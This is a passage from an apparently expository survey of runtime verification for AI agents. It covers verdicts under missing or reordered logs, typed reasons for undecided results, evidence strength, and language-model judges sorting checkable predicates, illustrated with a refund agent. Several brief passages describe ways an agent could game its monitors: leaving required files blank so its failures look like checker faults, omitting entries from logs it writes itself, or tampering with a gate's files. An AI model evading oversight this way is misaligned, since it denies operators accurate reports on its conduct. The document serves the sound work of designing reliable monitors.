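R3 is a more hopeful case. To check a rule about where data may go, a verifier needs to know where the data came from, which an ordinary log of tool calls does not record. Provenance tracking records this by labelling data when the agent reads it and following the labels into later actions. If the shop's customer records were labelled, it could distinguish a courier file that contains a home address from one that contains only a parcel number.

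### Monitors based on knowledge

A third verdict lets a verifier stay sound even when some runs look the same to it. Bollig defines a monitor of this kind with a logic of knowledge. The observer has a model of the system, which is a set of possible runs, and sees only some of what happens at each step. It "knows" a statement if the statement is true of every run in the model that fits the observations so far. The verdict on a rule φ is then:

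- true, if the observer knows that φ holds;
- false, if the observer knows that φ fails;
- "?", otherwise.

If the observer sees everything and the model allows every run, these are the verdicts of LTL3.

Bollig illustrates the effect of a hidden event with four small systems. Translated to the shop example, the hidden event is a data leak, and the log contains one entry per step, either "routine" or "alarm". In each system, the agent may work forever without a leak, which produces only routine entries, or it may leak data once.

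| System | Log if a leak happens | Verdict on R3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Routine during the leak and for one more step, then alarms for ever | Violated two steps after the leak |
| B | Routine for ever | "?" for ever |
| C | Blank at the step of the leak, then routine for ever | Violated at once |
| D | Routine for any number of steps, then alarms for ever | Violated in the end, with no limit on the delay |

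In one run of system A, a leak occurs at step 3. The first four entries are routine. They fit a run with no leak, but also a run with a leak at step 3 or step 4, so the verdict is "?". The alarm at step 5 fits only a leak at step 3, so the observer now knows that the agent broke R3 and when it did so.

The observer must be able to count steps to tell System C from System B. If the logging tool left out blank entries, the two systems' logs would look identical and the observer could not detect the leak. Numbered entries or a regular signal from the recorder are therefore useful even when they carry no content, because they let the observer use a gap as evidence.

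Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer eventually learns of every hidden fault. Systems A, C and D are diagnosable, but only A and C have a fixed limit on how long this takes. System B is opaque, meaning the observer can never learn that the event took place. Designers want opacity when the event is a secret, but a verifier that has to detect leaks must avoid it.

R3 never becomes satisfied in these four systems, because a leak is always still possible. It can become satisfied under a model that rules out later leaks. In another of Bollig's examples, either an error or a harmless event occurs exactly once, and the other never occurs. An observer that sees the harmless event can therefore rule out an error. Similarly, if the shop's log is complete and its platform cuts the agent's outside connections when a person takes over the case, R3 is satisfied at the handover, provided nothing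 has leaked by then. LTL3 can never return that verdict for G ¬leak.

The verdicts are only as reliable as the model used to reach them. Nobody can dependably model what a language model will do next, so with agents the method looks most promising for facts about the surrounding platform, such as permissions, network connections and the behaviour of the logging tool.

### Six outcomes for imperfect information

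*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no model of the system, only a list of the facts it cannot tell apart. In the paper's example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and its monitor cannot always distinguish a cut from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. A standard LTL monitor treats a fact absent from an event as false, so if "cut" is missing, it proceeds as if the barrel were intact.

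Ferrando and Malvone change the standard construction in three ways:

1. They replace each fact with two explicit ones, "p is true" and "p is false", so that an event can also contain neither.
2. They group the facts that the monitor cannot tell apart. A group is true at a step if all its members are true, and false if all are false. In a mixed case the event contains nothing about the group.
3. They build three automata where LTL3 needs two. These track whether the run can still satisfy the rule, can still violate it, and can still leave it undefined.

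The outcome depends on which of these endings remain possible. The right-hand column adds what the shop's operator might do.

| Outcome | Endings still possible | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | satisfied | Stop checking this rule |
| Violated | violated | Stop the agent and deal with the damage |
| Undefined for good | undefined | Stop this monitor and look for evidence elsewhere |
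| Unknown, but can never be violated | satisfied, undefined | Wait for clear evidence that the agent kept the rule, and look elsewhere if none comes |
| Unknown, but can never be satisfied | violated, undefined | Examine the unclear event now, because waiting cannot clear the agent, and keep watching for a violation |
| Unknown | all three | Keep watching |

After event 4, R3 is unknown but can never be satisfied. The verifier cannot confirm "no leak at any step" once one step is unclear, although a leak that the log shows would still violate the rule. The opposite happens with the rule "the agent sends a confirmation at some point" if the text of an e-mail is missing from the log. A later, legible confirmation would satisfy the rule, but nothing can now establish a violation. R1 would be permanently undefined if the log used the single entry "account operation" for both identity checks and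 refunds. After the first such entry, no later event could show whether the check came first.

"Can never be violated" means that the monitor can never establish a violation, but the agent may still have broken the rule. If the illegible e-mail was an advertisement, the customer may never receive a confirmation, yet the monitor will never return "violated". An operator who treated this outcome as a pass would repeat the mistake of counting undecided as satisfied.

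In the rover's test run, the first barrel had a cut and the rover detected gamma radiation, but the monitor received neither fact. A standard monitor returned "satisfied" for the rule that the rover at some point finds a barrel without a cut and moves on to the next, and "violated" for the rule that the rover returns to base only under gamma radiation. Both verdicts were unfounded. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor returns "can never be violated" for the first rule and "can never be satisfied" for the second, and the rover's controller could respond by taking another picture. They also prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information about the run would return the same verdict.

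Like Kleene's tables, the monitor sometimes misses an answer because it evaluates the parts of a rule separately. If a barrel has a rust stain and no cut, the monitor calls "there is a cut or a rust stain" undefined, although the statement is certainly true.

The "rational monitor" of the title can also use a limited budget to tell members of a group apart. Each group takes a set amount of the budget and has a value that depends on how prominently its members appear in the rule. The monitor chooses the best set of groups within its budget. In the example, the budget is 3 units, separating cuts from rust takes 2, and separating the kinds of radiation takes 3. To refute the rule "no cut appears just after the rover reaches a barrel, or there is no gamma radiation at any barrel", the monitor needs both distinctions, which together would take 5. It can still refute the rule by dividing the run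 into windows of two events, separating the kinds of radiation in one window and cuts from rust in the next.

This works only in that order, and the monitor would have missed the violation if the order had been reversed. The two groups had equal payoffs, and breaking the tie in favour of the larger group happened to give the right choice. The shop faces a similar choice if opening attachments is slow or intrusive, and it could open only those that bear on a rule still undecided.

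### Lost and reordered events

Sometimes the recorder loses whole events, or the order in which they happened. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues studied a proposed "black box" for medical devices that saves a snapshot at regular intervals. Within one interval, the order of changes to different variables is partly lost. In their example, x changes from 2 to 3 while y goes from 4 to 3, then to 2 and back to 4. The change in x could come before, between or after the three changes in y, so the snapshot fits four different runs.

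A rule is true only if it is true on all four runs, and false only if it is false on all four. "x equalled y at some point" is true, because x and y are both 3 in two of the runs and both 2 in the other two. "x was greater than y at some point" is undecided, because it holds in three runs and fails in the one where x changes last. Wang and colleagues use Kleene's tables to combine the verdicts on a formula's parts, so their algorithm can also return "undecided" when the whole formula has the same value in every possible order.

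Listing every possible run soon becomes impractical. If a recorder loses ten events and each could have been one of three kinds, there are 59,049 possibilities. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) avoids the list by tracking the set of states the monitor could be in. The method starts from a loss model, which maps each symbol in the damaged log to the sequences of real events that could have produced it. At each symbol, the monitor moves every state in the set along each of those sequences.

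R1 has a three-state monitor with the states Waiting, Cleared and Breached. If the recorder marks each gap with the number of lost events, tracking gives the following:

| Log | Possible states | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| request, check, 5 lost, refund | Cleared | satisfied |
| request, refund, 2 lost | Breached | violated |
| request, 1 lost, refund | Cleared, Breached | undecided |
| request, 1 lost, refund, with a recorder that never loses checks | Breached | violated |

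The five lost events in the first row don't affect the verdict, because R1 was already settled. A single loss before the refund leaves the rule permanently undecided. The last row has the same log as the row above it but a stronger loss model, which assumes that the recorder never loses a check. Under that assumption the missing event cannot have been a check, so the refund came too early and the verdict is "violated". If the recorder does sometimes lose a check, that verdict could be false, so a loss model needs its own evidence.

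Kushwaha and colleagues use the example of a rule that a program must not change a collection and then keep stepping through it with the same iterator. With c for creating the iterator, n for taking the next element and u for updating the collection, an n after a u is a violation. If the recorder loses two events from the run cnnun, the log becomes c2un, where 2 marks the two lost events. This log fits four different runs, but they all end in "un", so the violation is certain. The run cnnunnun also breaks the rule, but it becomes cn2nn2 if the lost events include both updates. That log also fits a run with no updates, so the monitor misses the violation.

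The paper proves that tracking is optimal. Tracking never reports a false violation, and no other monitor with that guarantee catches a violation that tracking misses on the same damaged log. If any run that fits the log keeps the rule, "violated" might be false, so a monitor that avoids false violations cannot return it. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the paper also describes smaller, approximate monitors for large rules.

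The method works equally well for events that a monitor skips on purpose to save time. The shop's monitor can skip events after the identity check without affecting the verdict on R1, but skipping the opening events of a session could prevent it from reaching a verdict.

A set of possible states contains more information than the verdict "undecided". *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (Köhl, Dubslaff and Hermanns, 2024) keeps that information in the verdict and orders verdicts by how specific they are. When the observations fit several verdicts, the monitor returns the most specific verdict that covers them all. If the only specific verdicts are "satisfied" and "violated", the verdict that covers both is "undecided".

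With other verdicts the result is more useful. Their example is an e-mail system that can sign messages, encrypt them or do both, and the monitor has to work out which features are switched on:

| Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| sign | signing only, or both |
| sign, encrypt | both |
| sign, send | signing only |

The same method can also diagnose faults. The verdict is a list of possible combinations of faults. A fault is certain if it appears in every combination and possible if it appears in only some. If the shop's log fits both "R3 broken" and "R1 and R3 broken", the operator can act on R3 at once and needs further evidence only for R1. Köhl and colleagues generate these monitors from a model of the system and can allow for hidden events and network losses. Because they need such a model, their monitors, like Bollig's, are easier to build for a fixed platform than for the language model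 that runs on it.

### Interval verdicts

A verifier that has returned "undecided" can also identify what evidence would change its answer. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) defines such a verdict for robots that run on ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. The monitor queries the running system every few seconds to check whether the right programs and channels exist, but an unanswered query does not prove that a program is missing.

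The monitor therefore keeps two sets of facts. One contains the facts that it has established and the other those that it has not yet ruled out, so the actual facts lie somewhere between the two. Fixed rules then add whatever follows from each set. For example, a sender and a receiver of the same type of message on the same channel give a possible link. Call the resulting lower set ℓ and the upper set u. The specification also has two parts, the required facts L and the permitted facts Π. The verdict is:

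- PASS, if L ⊆ ℓ and u ⊆ Π;
- FAIL, if some required fact is outside u, or some fact in ℓ is outside Π;
- UNKNOWN, otherwise.

Let T be the actual facts and everything that follows from them. Adding facts never removes conclusions, so ℓ ⊆ T ⊆ u. If the verdict is PASS, then L ⊆ ℓ ⊆ T ⊆ u ⊆ Π, so T contains every required fact and no forbidden one. If the verdict is FAIL, T lacks a required fact or contains a forbidden one. Both verdicts are therefore sound as long as the two sets are sound.

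A monitor can prove that a forbidden program is running by seeing it once, but to prove that a required program is missing, it needs a search that would have found the program. Without such a search, the verdict can stay UNKNOWN forever. If the monitor samples at least every h seconds, gets a complete picture once the system has been stable for δ seconds, and reports within η seconds, it takes at most δ + h + η seconds to report any violation that lasts long enough.

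In the case study, Damera and Baras ran a simpler monitor on software they had generated for a ground robot with eleven programs. The monitor found all three faults they had introduced, and it counted expectations without a definite value as "not compared" instead of as agreeing. They did not test the interval verdict in the case study, so only the proof supports it.

Suppose the refund agent's session is over but the record of its outgoing messages is incomplete. The shop requires a confirmation and forbids customer data in the courier's file. The available evidence doesn't show whether either rule was followed, so the verdict under this definition is UNKNOWN. A PASS requires evidence that the confirmation was sent and that the file contained no customer data. A complete message record without a confirmation, or a copy of the file with a home address in it, is enough for a FAIL.

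A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict without knowing which individual facts are true. Damera and Baras give an abstract example in which either of two facts, a or b, would establish a required fact. The monitor has not confirmed or ruled out either one, so it returns UNKNOWN. But if other evidence shows that exactly one of them is true, the requirement holds whichever it is. They therefore define a sharper verdict, which is PASS if every combination of facts that fits the evidence meets the specification and FAIL if none does.

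In the shop example, a could be a confirmation by e-mail and b a confirmation by text message. A count from the messaging service showing that one confirmation went out would be enough for a verdict, even if it did not show which kind was sent. The shop has to get this count from the service. It cannot assume that the agent sent a confirmation just because the rules require one, since that is what the verifier is supposed to check.

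## Typed reasons for an undecided verdict

Of the three rules left undecided after event 4 of the refund run, R2 calls for waiting, R3 for a copy of the courier's file, and R4 for a human reader. If the verifier returns only "undecided", the operator has to work out which response each one needs. A typed verdict includes the reason as a machine-readable code from a fixed list, so other software can use it too.

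### A missing record read as zero

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a small example of what can happen without a typed verdict. A program has to divide a 600 kW demand for electrical power between two data centres, F-A and F-B. F-B has 400 kW to spare, and there is no record for F-A. The first version of the program used a common shortcut that replaces a missing value with zero, so it reported a completed allocation of 400 kW and a shortage of 200 kW. That shortage had no basis, because F-A might have had enough spare capacity to cover it.

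The second version followed a written contract that required it to distinguish a missing record from a verified zero and never to report a shortage while records were missing. It returned "insufficient_evidence", named F-A as the site with the missing record and left out the allocation figures. In another test, F-A had a record that read 0 kW, and both versions correctly reported a shortage of 200 kW.

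The typed outcome prevented a false report and showed the operator which record to fetch. The case study has only three scenarios, run on ordinary code without a language model, so it illustrates the mistake but can't show how common it is.

A larger test comes from *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026), which presents a system for assessing agents that act on databases and other stored records. Gao ran agents on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and then removed fields that the checker needed from 192 copies of the records. For every copy, the raw checker returned FAIL, and a version that first tested whether the record was complete returned UNKNOWN. The agents had met the obligations on returned goods in 187 of the 192 original runs, so nearly all of the raw checker's FAIL verdicts were wrong.

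Song proposes giving every piece of required evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. An empty match means the search worked and found nothing. Whether that counts as proof of absence depends on how complete the source is, and someone who knows the source must decide this when writing the contract.

### Eight reasons and their remedies

The sources use different names for their reasons, and none of them has a separate code for every reason in this table.

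| Reason | Refund-agent case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent has issued a refund but has not yet sent the confirmation | Wait, and check again when the session closes |
| Evidence missing | The log has the size of the courier's file but not its contents | Get a copy of the file, and log contents in future |
| Evidence stale or inadmissible | The order record is a month old, or the only proof of payment is the agent's own message | Fetch the record again, or ask the payment service |
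| Rule not applicable | The rule covers business customers, and this customer is a private person | None for this run; leave it out of the count for that rule |
| Situation never exercised | Refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, and no customer has asked for one | Stage a test with a large refund |
| Rule not checkable by this method | The reason for the refund must be "adequate" | Give the question to a person or a language model, or rewrite the rule |
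| Verifier failed | The verifier's query to the payment service timed out | Repair the verifier and run it again |
| Wrong run or wrong version | The verifier compared a July refund with the June policy | Run the check again with the right log and policy |

Pending is the only reason in the table that time alone can remove. (Some verifiers that read rules in plain language have a single N/A label for several of these cases.)

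A fault in the verifier can look like a finding about the thing it checks. Over nineteen days in 2026, a directory service sent frequent requests to a web server and counted 3,008 HTTP 429 ("too many requests") responses. Melchiorre Oliva tested the same address once a day over the same period and recorded none. The directory service had caused the refusals by sending requests too often, so they were not evidence of how the server treats other callers.

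This episode led to a new rule in Krausz (2026), *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, requiring anyone who publishes a count of negative findings to first list the status codes behind them. The document is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, outside any of the IETF's publication streams, and not a standard. It describes a check, run before an agent acts, on the factual claims the agent relies on.

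An earlier version of the draft had four verdicts. The version of 1 October 2026 renames them and adds reason codes:

| Old verdict | New verdict | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| supported | verified | "instrument_failure" if the verifier malfunctioned |
| refuted | contradicted | "instrument_failure" if the verifier malfunctioned |
| unverifiable | indeterminate | "divergence", "absence" or "instrument_failure" |
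| unknown | not_evaluated | "instrument_failure" if the verifier malfunctioned |

The change is mainly meant to separate findings about a claim from failures of the verifier. Previously, "unverifiable" could describe either a claim without evidence or a verifier that had crashed. Under the new rules, a verifier that times out must report "instrument_failure". Two other codes cover checks that ran properly but reached no result. "Absence" means the check produced no signal, and "divergence" means that sources conflict and the verifier can't tell which is wrong. For example, a shop's books may show a refund of 40 euros while the bank shows 30. More evidence of the same kind may not resolve the conflict, so somebody has to find out which record is wrong.

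The new vocabulary has had little public testing. The developer of one verifier has published five test cases and reports that his verifier passes them all. In one, he forces an internal error and the verifier correctly returns not_evaluated with "instrument_failure". Krausz, who has not repeated the tests, points out that this does not prove the verifier catches every internal error.

In the draft, the age of a set of evidence depends on when the verifier retrieved its oldest item. An auditor may use stale evidence to review a past action, but nobody may use it to approve a new one. Suppose the agent looks up an order on Monday, finds that it qualifies for a refund and pays. On Friday, that record can still help show that the refund was justified, but the agent needs a fresh record before it pays again.

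Evidence can also be recent and complete but too weak. RAILS is a proposed protocol for deciding whether an agent has met its obligations and what should happen to the money. In it, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, sort evidence into six classes:

| Class | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's own unverified report |
| SIGN | A statement that the agent has signed |
| WIT | A statement signed by a third-party witness |
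| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result |
| ATT | A record certified by protected hardware or a similarly secure system |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof |

Each class is stronger than those above it, except that WIT and REC have no order between them. A witness confirms having seen an event, while a receipt shows that a system processed a transaction. A verdict is only as strong as the weakest evidence behind it, and the parties set a minimum class in advance. If the shop requires a receipt from the payment service, a verdict based on the agent's message "refund sent" does not affect the result, even at 99% confidence. A combined result without sufficient evidence becomes UNVERIFIABLE or DISPUTED.

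This rule oddly gives verifiers a reason to look at less evidence. If the minimum is a receipt, a verifier that relied on the receipt alone meets it, but one that also relied on a witness statement loses its vote, because a witness statement doesn't count as at least as strong as a receipt.

Mix-ups of runs and versions are hard to detect because every file may be genuine. Gao took the records of six runs and made eight altered versions of each, for example by attaching a different specification or the data of another run. A check that compared only the files' digital fingerprints accepted 36 of the 48 altered records because the files themselves were consistent. The full check refused all 48, classing 42 as invalid and six as unavailable, and accepted the records again once Gao restored the originals.

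AgentEval therefore separates how well the agent behaved from whether the verdict is still usable. If the shop changes its refund policy in July, a PASS from June stays in the history because the change cannot affect what the agent did, but the shop can't present it as a verdict under the new policy. A FAIL would also stay in the history, so nobody could erase a violation by changing the specification afterwards.

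### Where the reason goes

The simplest design reserves a separate verdict for one cause, or a very short list of causes. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent that attempts a task repeatedly, up to a fixed limit, while an independent gate checks each result. The gate returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY. It may return INCAPACITY only if the call to the gate was malformed, or if a file that the agent is forbidden to write, such as the gate's own code or reference data, is missing or unreadable.

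The person who sets up the task lists the forbidden files before the run, mainly to prevent tampering. The list also determines who is responsible for a broken file. If the gate cannot read a file because its format is damaged, the verdict is REJECT when the file is the agent's refund report and INCAPACITY when it is the shop's price list. The error message may be the same in both cases, but the gate can use the list of forbidden files to choose the verdict without inferring the cause or querying the agent.

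A task ends in HALT if the agent runs out of attempts without a PASS, and in ERROR if the gate returns INCAPACITY. The operator should look at the agent's work after a HALT and at the checking system after an ERROR.

Ardur's *Verifier Contract v0.1* includes more causes under its third verdict. It specifies a verifier that compares each of an agent's actions with a declared mission and a grant of permissions. Its verdicts are compliant, violation and insufficient_evidence, and a verifier may not count insufficient_evidence as either of the other two. Insufficient_evidence applies when a required field is missing or unusable, or when there is a "hidden hop", meaning that the verifier can detect a sub-agent's action but cannot trace who delegated it.

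Some failures of identity or version count as violations rather than leaving the verdict undecided. In Ardur, the verdict is "violation" if the agent's available tools no longer match the approved set, even if the substituted tool looks harmless. AgentEval treats a version mismatch as INVALID and not as bad behaviour, but its rule applies when the assessor has attached the wrong specification or run to a record of what the agent did, not when the agent acts with unapproved tools.

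Ardur gives reasons in two layers. The user sees one of a few general reasons, such as "policy_denied" or "insufficient_evidence", because a detailed refusal could help an attacker map the rules. Auditors get a second code, but it is still coarse for missing evidence, since a hidden hop and a missing field both appear as "telemetry_missing". To find out what was missing, an auditor needs the detailed record, which the specification recommends but does not require.

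The order of the checks can also hide a violation. The specification checks for missing fields before it checks whether the policy allows the action. If an agent calls a forbidden tool and the log entry lacks a required timestamp, the verdict is insufficient_evidence, even though the tool's name alone establishes the violation. AgentEval avoids this by combining obligations the way Kleene's strong "and" does.

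*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts its own configuration and keeps the verdict separate from the reason for it. The verifier returns PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE. After FAIL or INDETERMINATE, a separate diagnosis identifies which part of the configuration was probably inadequate: the model, the context it can read, its tools, permissions, memory, resources, limits on time and retries, or limits on interaction. Another label covers cases that are unresolved or unrelated to the configuration.

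Each diagnosis points to a remedy, and AgentBetta tries to change only the deficient part. If a refund fails because the agent lacks permission for large amounts, a stronger model would cost more without helping. AgentBetta can request the permission but cannot grant it to itself. On a benchmark built for the study, every deficiency AgentBetta reported was real (precision 1.000), but it missed some others, which lowered its F1 score to 0.819.

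These diagnoses explain why the agent fell short, but the verifier may be undecided for a different reason. If the verifier cannot open the payment records, for example, giving the agent more tools will not produce a verdict. None of the eight labels for the agent's configuration fits this case, so a shop using AgentBetta would still need separate labels for problems on the verifier's side.

RAILS has no reason codes for individual verifiers. Each verifier returns PASS, FAIL, ABSTAIN or DISPUTED, along with a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence it relied on, an estimate of any loss, and its role, such as receipt checker or human arbiter. A reader can sometimes infer a reason from these fields. If a receipt checker returns ABSTAIN and lists no evidence, that suggests there was no receipt, but the checker could also have failed. The protocol also relies on verifiers to report their evidence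 honestly.

| Scheme | Decided verdicts | Undecided verdicts | How it gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval, by Gao | PASS, FAIL, PARTIAL | UNKNOWN, INVALID | A reason for each check, and INVALID for a mismatch of run or version |
| Bounded Loops, by Bhardwaj and colleagues | PASS, REJECT | INCAPACITY | The verdict itself, which has only two permitted causes |
| AgentBetta, by Babu | PASS, FAIL | INDETERMINATE | A separate diagnosis of the agent's configuration |
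| RAILS, by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan | PASS, FAIL | ABSTAIN, DISPUTED | No code, but a confidence and a list of the evidence used |
| Ardur | compliant, violation | insufficient_evidence | A general reason for users and a second code for auditors |
| Internet-Draft by Krausz | verified, contradicted | indeterminate, not_evaluated | "instrument_failure", "divergence" or "absence" |

PARTIAL appears among the decided verdicts because Gao's analysis of the retail runs counts it as a failure to meet every obligation. None of the six schemes has a separate verdict for "pending". Several of them assess finished work or single actions, which are seldom pending, but a shop that monitors open sessions would have to add such a verdict.

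Reasons can also get lost between the verifier and the person who needs them. In the Internet-Draft, the published rules for turning verdicts into recommendations are older than the reason codes. They convert both indeterminate and not_evaluated into "unverifiable", which erases part of the new distinction. Song gives the example of a program that returns "insufficient_evidence" while the screen shows a green card marked "Confirmed". Song therefore makes the user interface part of the contract, so it must not present a result as more certain than the program reported.

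### Is "nothing to check" an answer?

The schemes differ most when the thing to be checked does not exist. Suppose the shop requires the agent to file a list of the receipts it has examined, and the file is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues require a verdict of REJECT. The gate has read the file and found it empty, and a verdict of INCAPACITY would discard that finding.

There is also a practical reason to give empty files REJECT rather than INCAPACITY. After REJECT, the agent can try again if it has attempts left. INCAPACITY ends the task and sends the operator to look for a fault in the checker, which here is working correctly. If empty files led to INCAPACITY, an agent could make its own failures look like checker faults by leaving its files blank.

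Bhardwaj and colleagues are also worried about checks that pass because there is nothing to examine, a defect they call vacuity. They found 47 gates with this defect in a set of 57 tasks from their own catalogue, all in code that had passed review. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of genuine sources, so it passed an invented case from an unknown series of law reports without examining it. This is strong evidence against treating "nothing to check" as a pass, but weaker evidence for REJECT, because an undecided verdict would also have exposed the problem.

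The case for leaving a verdict undecided is strongest when the agent was not responsible for supplying the missing information. In one group of AgentEval's tasks, an agent had to ask for clarification, and the reply determined which document it should produce. Gao compared runs with a trusted reply to matching runs without one. In five of the six complete pairs, the verdict changed from PASS to UNKNOWN when the reply was missing, and in the sixth it was FAIL both times.

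A simpler check that looked only for the right document marked all six runs without a reply as failures, but in five of them the agent had asked and nobody had answered. The refund agent would be in the same position if it asked a customer with two orders which one to refund and the customer never replied. There were only six pairs, and the agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so the missing reply may not explain every change.

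Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, study situations that never come up. Their agent is a simulated decision-maker that responds to changing demand and stock levels, not a language model. They divided its decisions into 24 components and looked at each under three levels of demand, which gave 72 units to test for faults they had planted.

The verifier first checks whether the agent's normal behaviour produces enough evidence about a unit. It divides the data into 15 batches and requires at least 12 relevant observations in at least 14 of them. Of the 72 units, 55 met this condition, and the other 17 received the verdict REFERENCE_ABSTAIN. A second test checks, batch by batch, whether both the earlier data and the current data contain enough observations. One more unit failed this test and received the verdict RUNTIME_ABSTAIN.

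For the remaining components, the share of the agent's activity that passed through the altered decisions predicted detection better than the number of altered decisions did. A fault can therefore affect much of a component and still be very hard to detect if the agent rarely uses the affected part. On fault-free data, the verifier raised no consistent false alarm for any of the 20 components it could test. With so few components, the true rate of such alarms could still be as high as 13.9% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

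Zhu and Chang argue that a verifier should report "not testable here" as a separate outcome. Reporting a failure instead would confuse a lack of evidence with a lack of ability, and they consider reporting a success even worse.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the shop asks who was supposed to supply what is missing. An empty list of receipts is a failure because the agent was responsible for the list, but a missing reply leaves the verdict open because the customer was responsible for it. Bounded Loops might reach the same result, since it would count a missing reply as INCAPACITY if the shop kept replies in a file that the agent could not write.

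The rule about refunds above 500 euros is different, because no file is missing. If no customer asks for such a refund during a run, the agent has kept the rule and "satisfied" is a sound verdict, but it is no evidence that the agent would seek approval for a large refund. The shop should record the pass and separately count the runs in which a customer asked for a refund above 500 euros. If that count is zero, it is still undecided whether the agent would follow the rule when it applies, however many runs have passed.

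Missing log entries remain difficult because the right verdict depends on who writes the log. If the platform writes it, a gap is not evidence about the agent, and the right verdict is "insufficient evidence". If the agent writes it, that verdict would let the agent avoid a finding by leaving out an entry. As in Bounded Loops, the shop can decide this before the run by listing the records the agent must produce. If one of those is missing, the agent has violated its duty to keep records, but the rule that the missing entry would have settled stays undecided.

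## Rules that need judgement rather than code

R4 requires an adequate reason for a refund, and the refund agent recorded "item not as expected". Code can check that the reason is not blank, has at least ten characters or is on an approved list, but an agent could pass all three tests with a reason unrelated to the customer's complaint. The shop could rewrite R4 as "the reason is on the approved list", which code can decide, but the agent could satisfy that rule by picking any entry.

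Many rules combine conditions that code can check with conditions that need judgement. "The agent records an adequate reason within an hour of the refund" contains two such conditions, or predicates. Code can check the time limit by comparing two timestamps. A judge, here a language model that reads the case and decides whether the agent kept the rule, has to assess whether the reason is adequate. If the agent recorded the reason two hours late, it broke the rule even if the reason was adequate, so the shop doesn't need to pay for a call to the judge.

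Someone first has to sort the predicates into those that code can check and those that need judgement. A shop with four rules can do this by hand. A bank whose agent works under outside regulations may have thousands of predicates, so its designers will be tempted to let a language model sort them.

### Who decides what code can check

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can reliably sort predicates into those that code can check and those that need judgement, and named the two possible errors over-claiming and under-claiming. Suppose a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days. Deciding which conflicts are material takes judgement. The firm over-claims if it sends that predicate to code, because the code may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict and so certify materiality that nobody assessed. It under-claims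 if it sends the three-day limit to a judge, because it then pays for a model call to compare two dates.

Over-claiming means deciding a case that should have been marked unverifiable. It is hard to notice because the verdict looks like any other and lacks the reason code that would have sent the case to a reader. Under-claiming is easier to notice because it increases the review bill.

Rhodes collected 832 predicates and asked four models to label each one "decidable" (a fixed procedure gives the exact answer) or "judgment". The models could not hedge. The predicates came from six sources:

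- 120 instructions that code can check, such as a minimum word count, and 80 open-ended tasks that clearly need judgement;
- 175 predicates from the EU AI Act and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US securities firms;
- 73 predicates from the rules of a credit agent in actual use;
- 328 synthetic predicates with known answers.

On the 200 clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the regulatory text, κ was only between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the EU AI Act predicates, 52% of the FINRA predicates and 33% of the credit agent's predicates.

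The next table shows how often each model made each mistake. Over-claiming is a share of the predicates that need judgement, and under-claiming is a share of those that code can settle. (Three of the smaller regulatory figures follow from the paper's other numbers.)

| Model | Over-claiming, regulatory text | Under-claiming, regulatory text | Over-claiming, agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
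| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on rules for agents, so a firm that chose it for its caution on one set would have misjudged it on the other. Rhodes attributes the difference to wording. Rules for agents often name a field, such as "customer_consent_logged", which makes checking them look like a simple lookup. But the agent writes that field, so code that reads it relies only on the agent's own account.

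The models' labels were not always consistent either. When Rhodes reworded the predicates neutrally, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested ones and 5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o changed its label on 44% and 7%, respectively. Llama changed its label no more often on contested predicates than on clear ones.

The size of these errors is less certain than the disagreement. Another language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. Only 24 of the agent predicates counted as needing judgement, and the rule-set listed 20 of those as needing both code and judgement. On the other four, GPT-4o over-claimed on three and Opus on one. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules. The models again agreed poorly (κ of 0.34 to 0.48), but all of them tended to under-claim. The evidence that models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that they err in opposite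 directions.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are also 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. The study's only reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did worse. It over-claimed on 92% of the agent predicates that need judgement.

Vague instructions do not explain the disagreement. Rhodes wrote longer instructions with a decision procedure and eight worked examples, and disagreement on the EU AI Act fell from 65% to 34%. But the models correctly labelled only 57.7% of the 71 regulatory predicates on which they newly agreed, while labelling all of them "decidable" would have scored 74.6%. With eight different but equally correct examples, 75.9% of the newly agreed labels were correct. The longer instructions did not reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

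### The price of each mistake

Rhodes sets out the costs in a simple model. Let N be the number of checks in a period, c the price of a judge call, q the share of checks that go to code, f the share of those that needed judgement, and L the expected loss from each such mistake. Code costs almost nothing to run, so:

- the bill for judge calls is N(1 − q)c;
- the expected loss from over-claiming is NqfL.

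There is also a cost for labelling the predicates, writing the checks and testing them again when the system changes.

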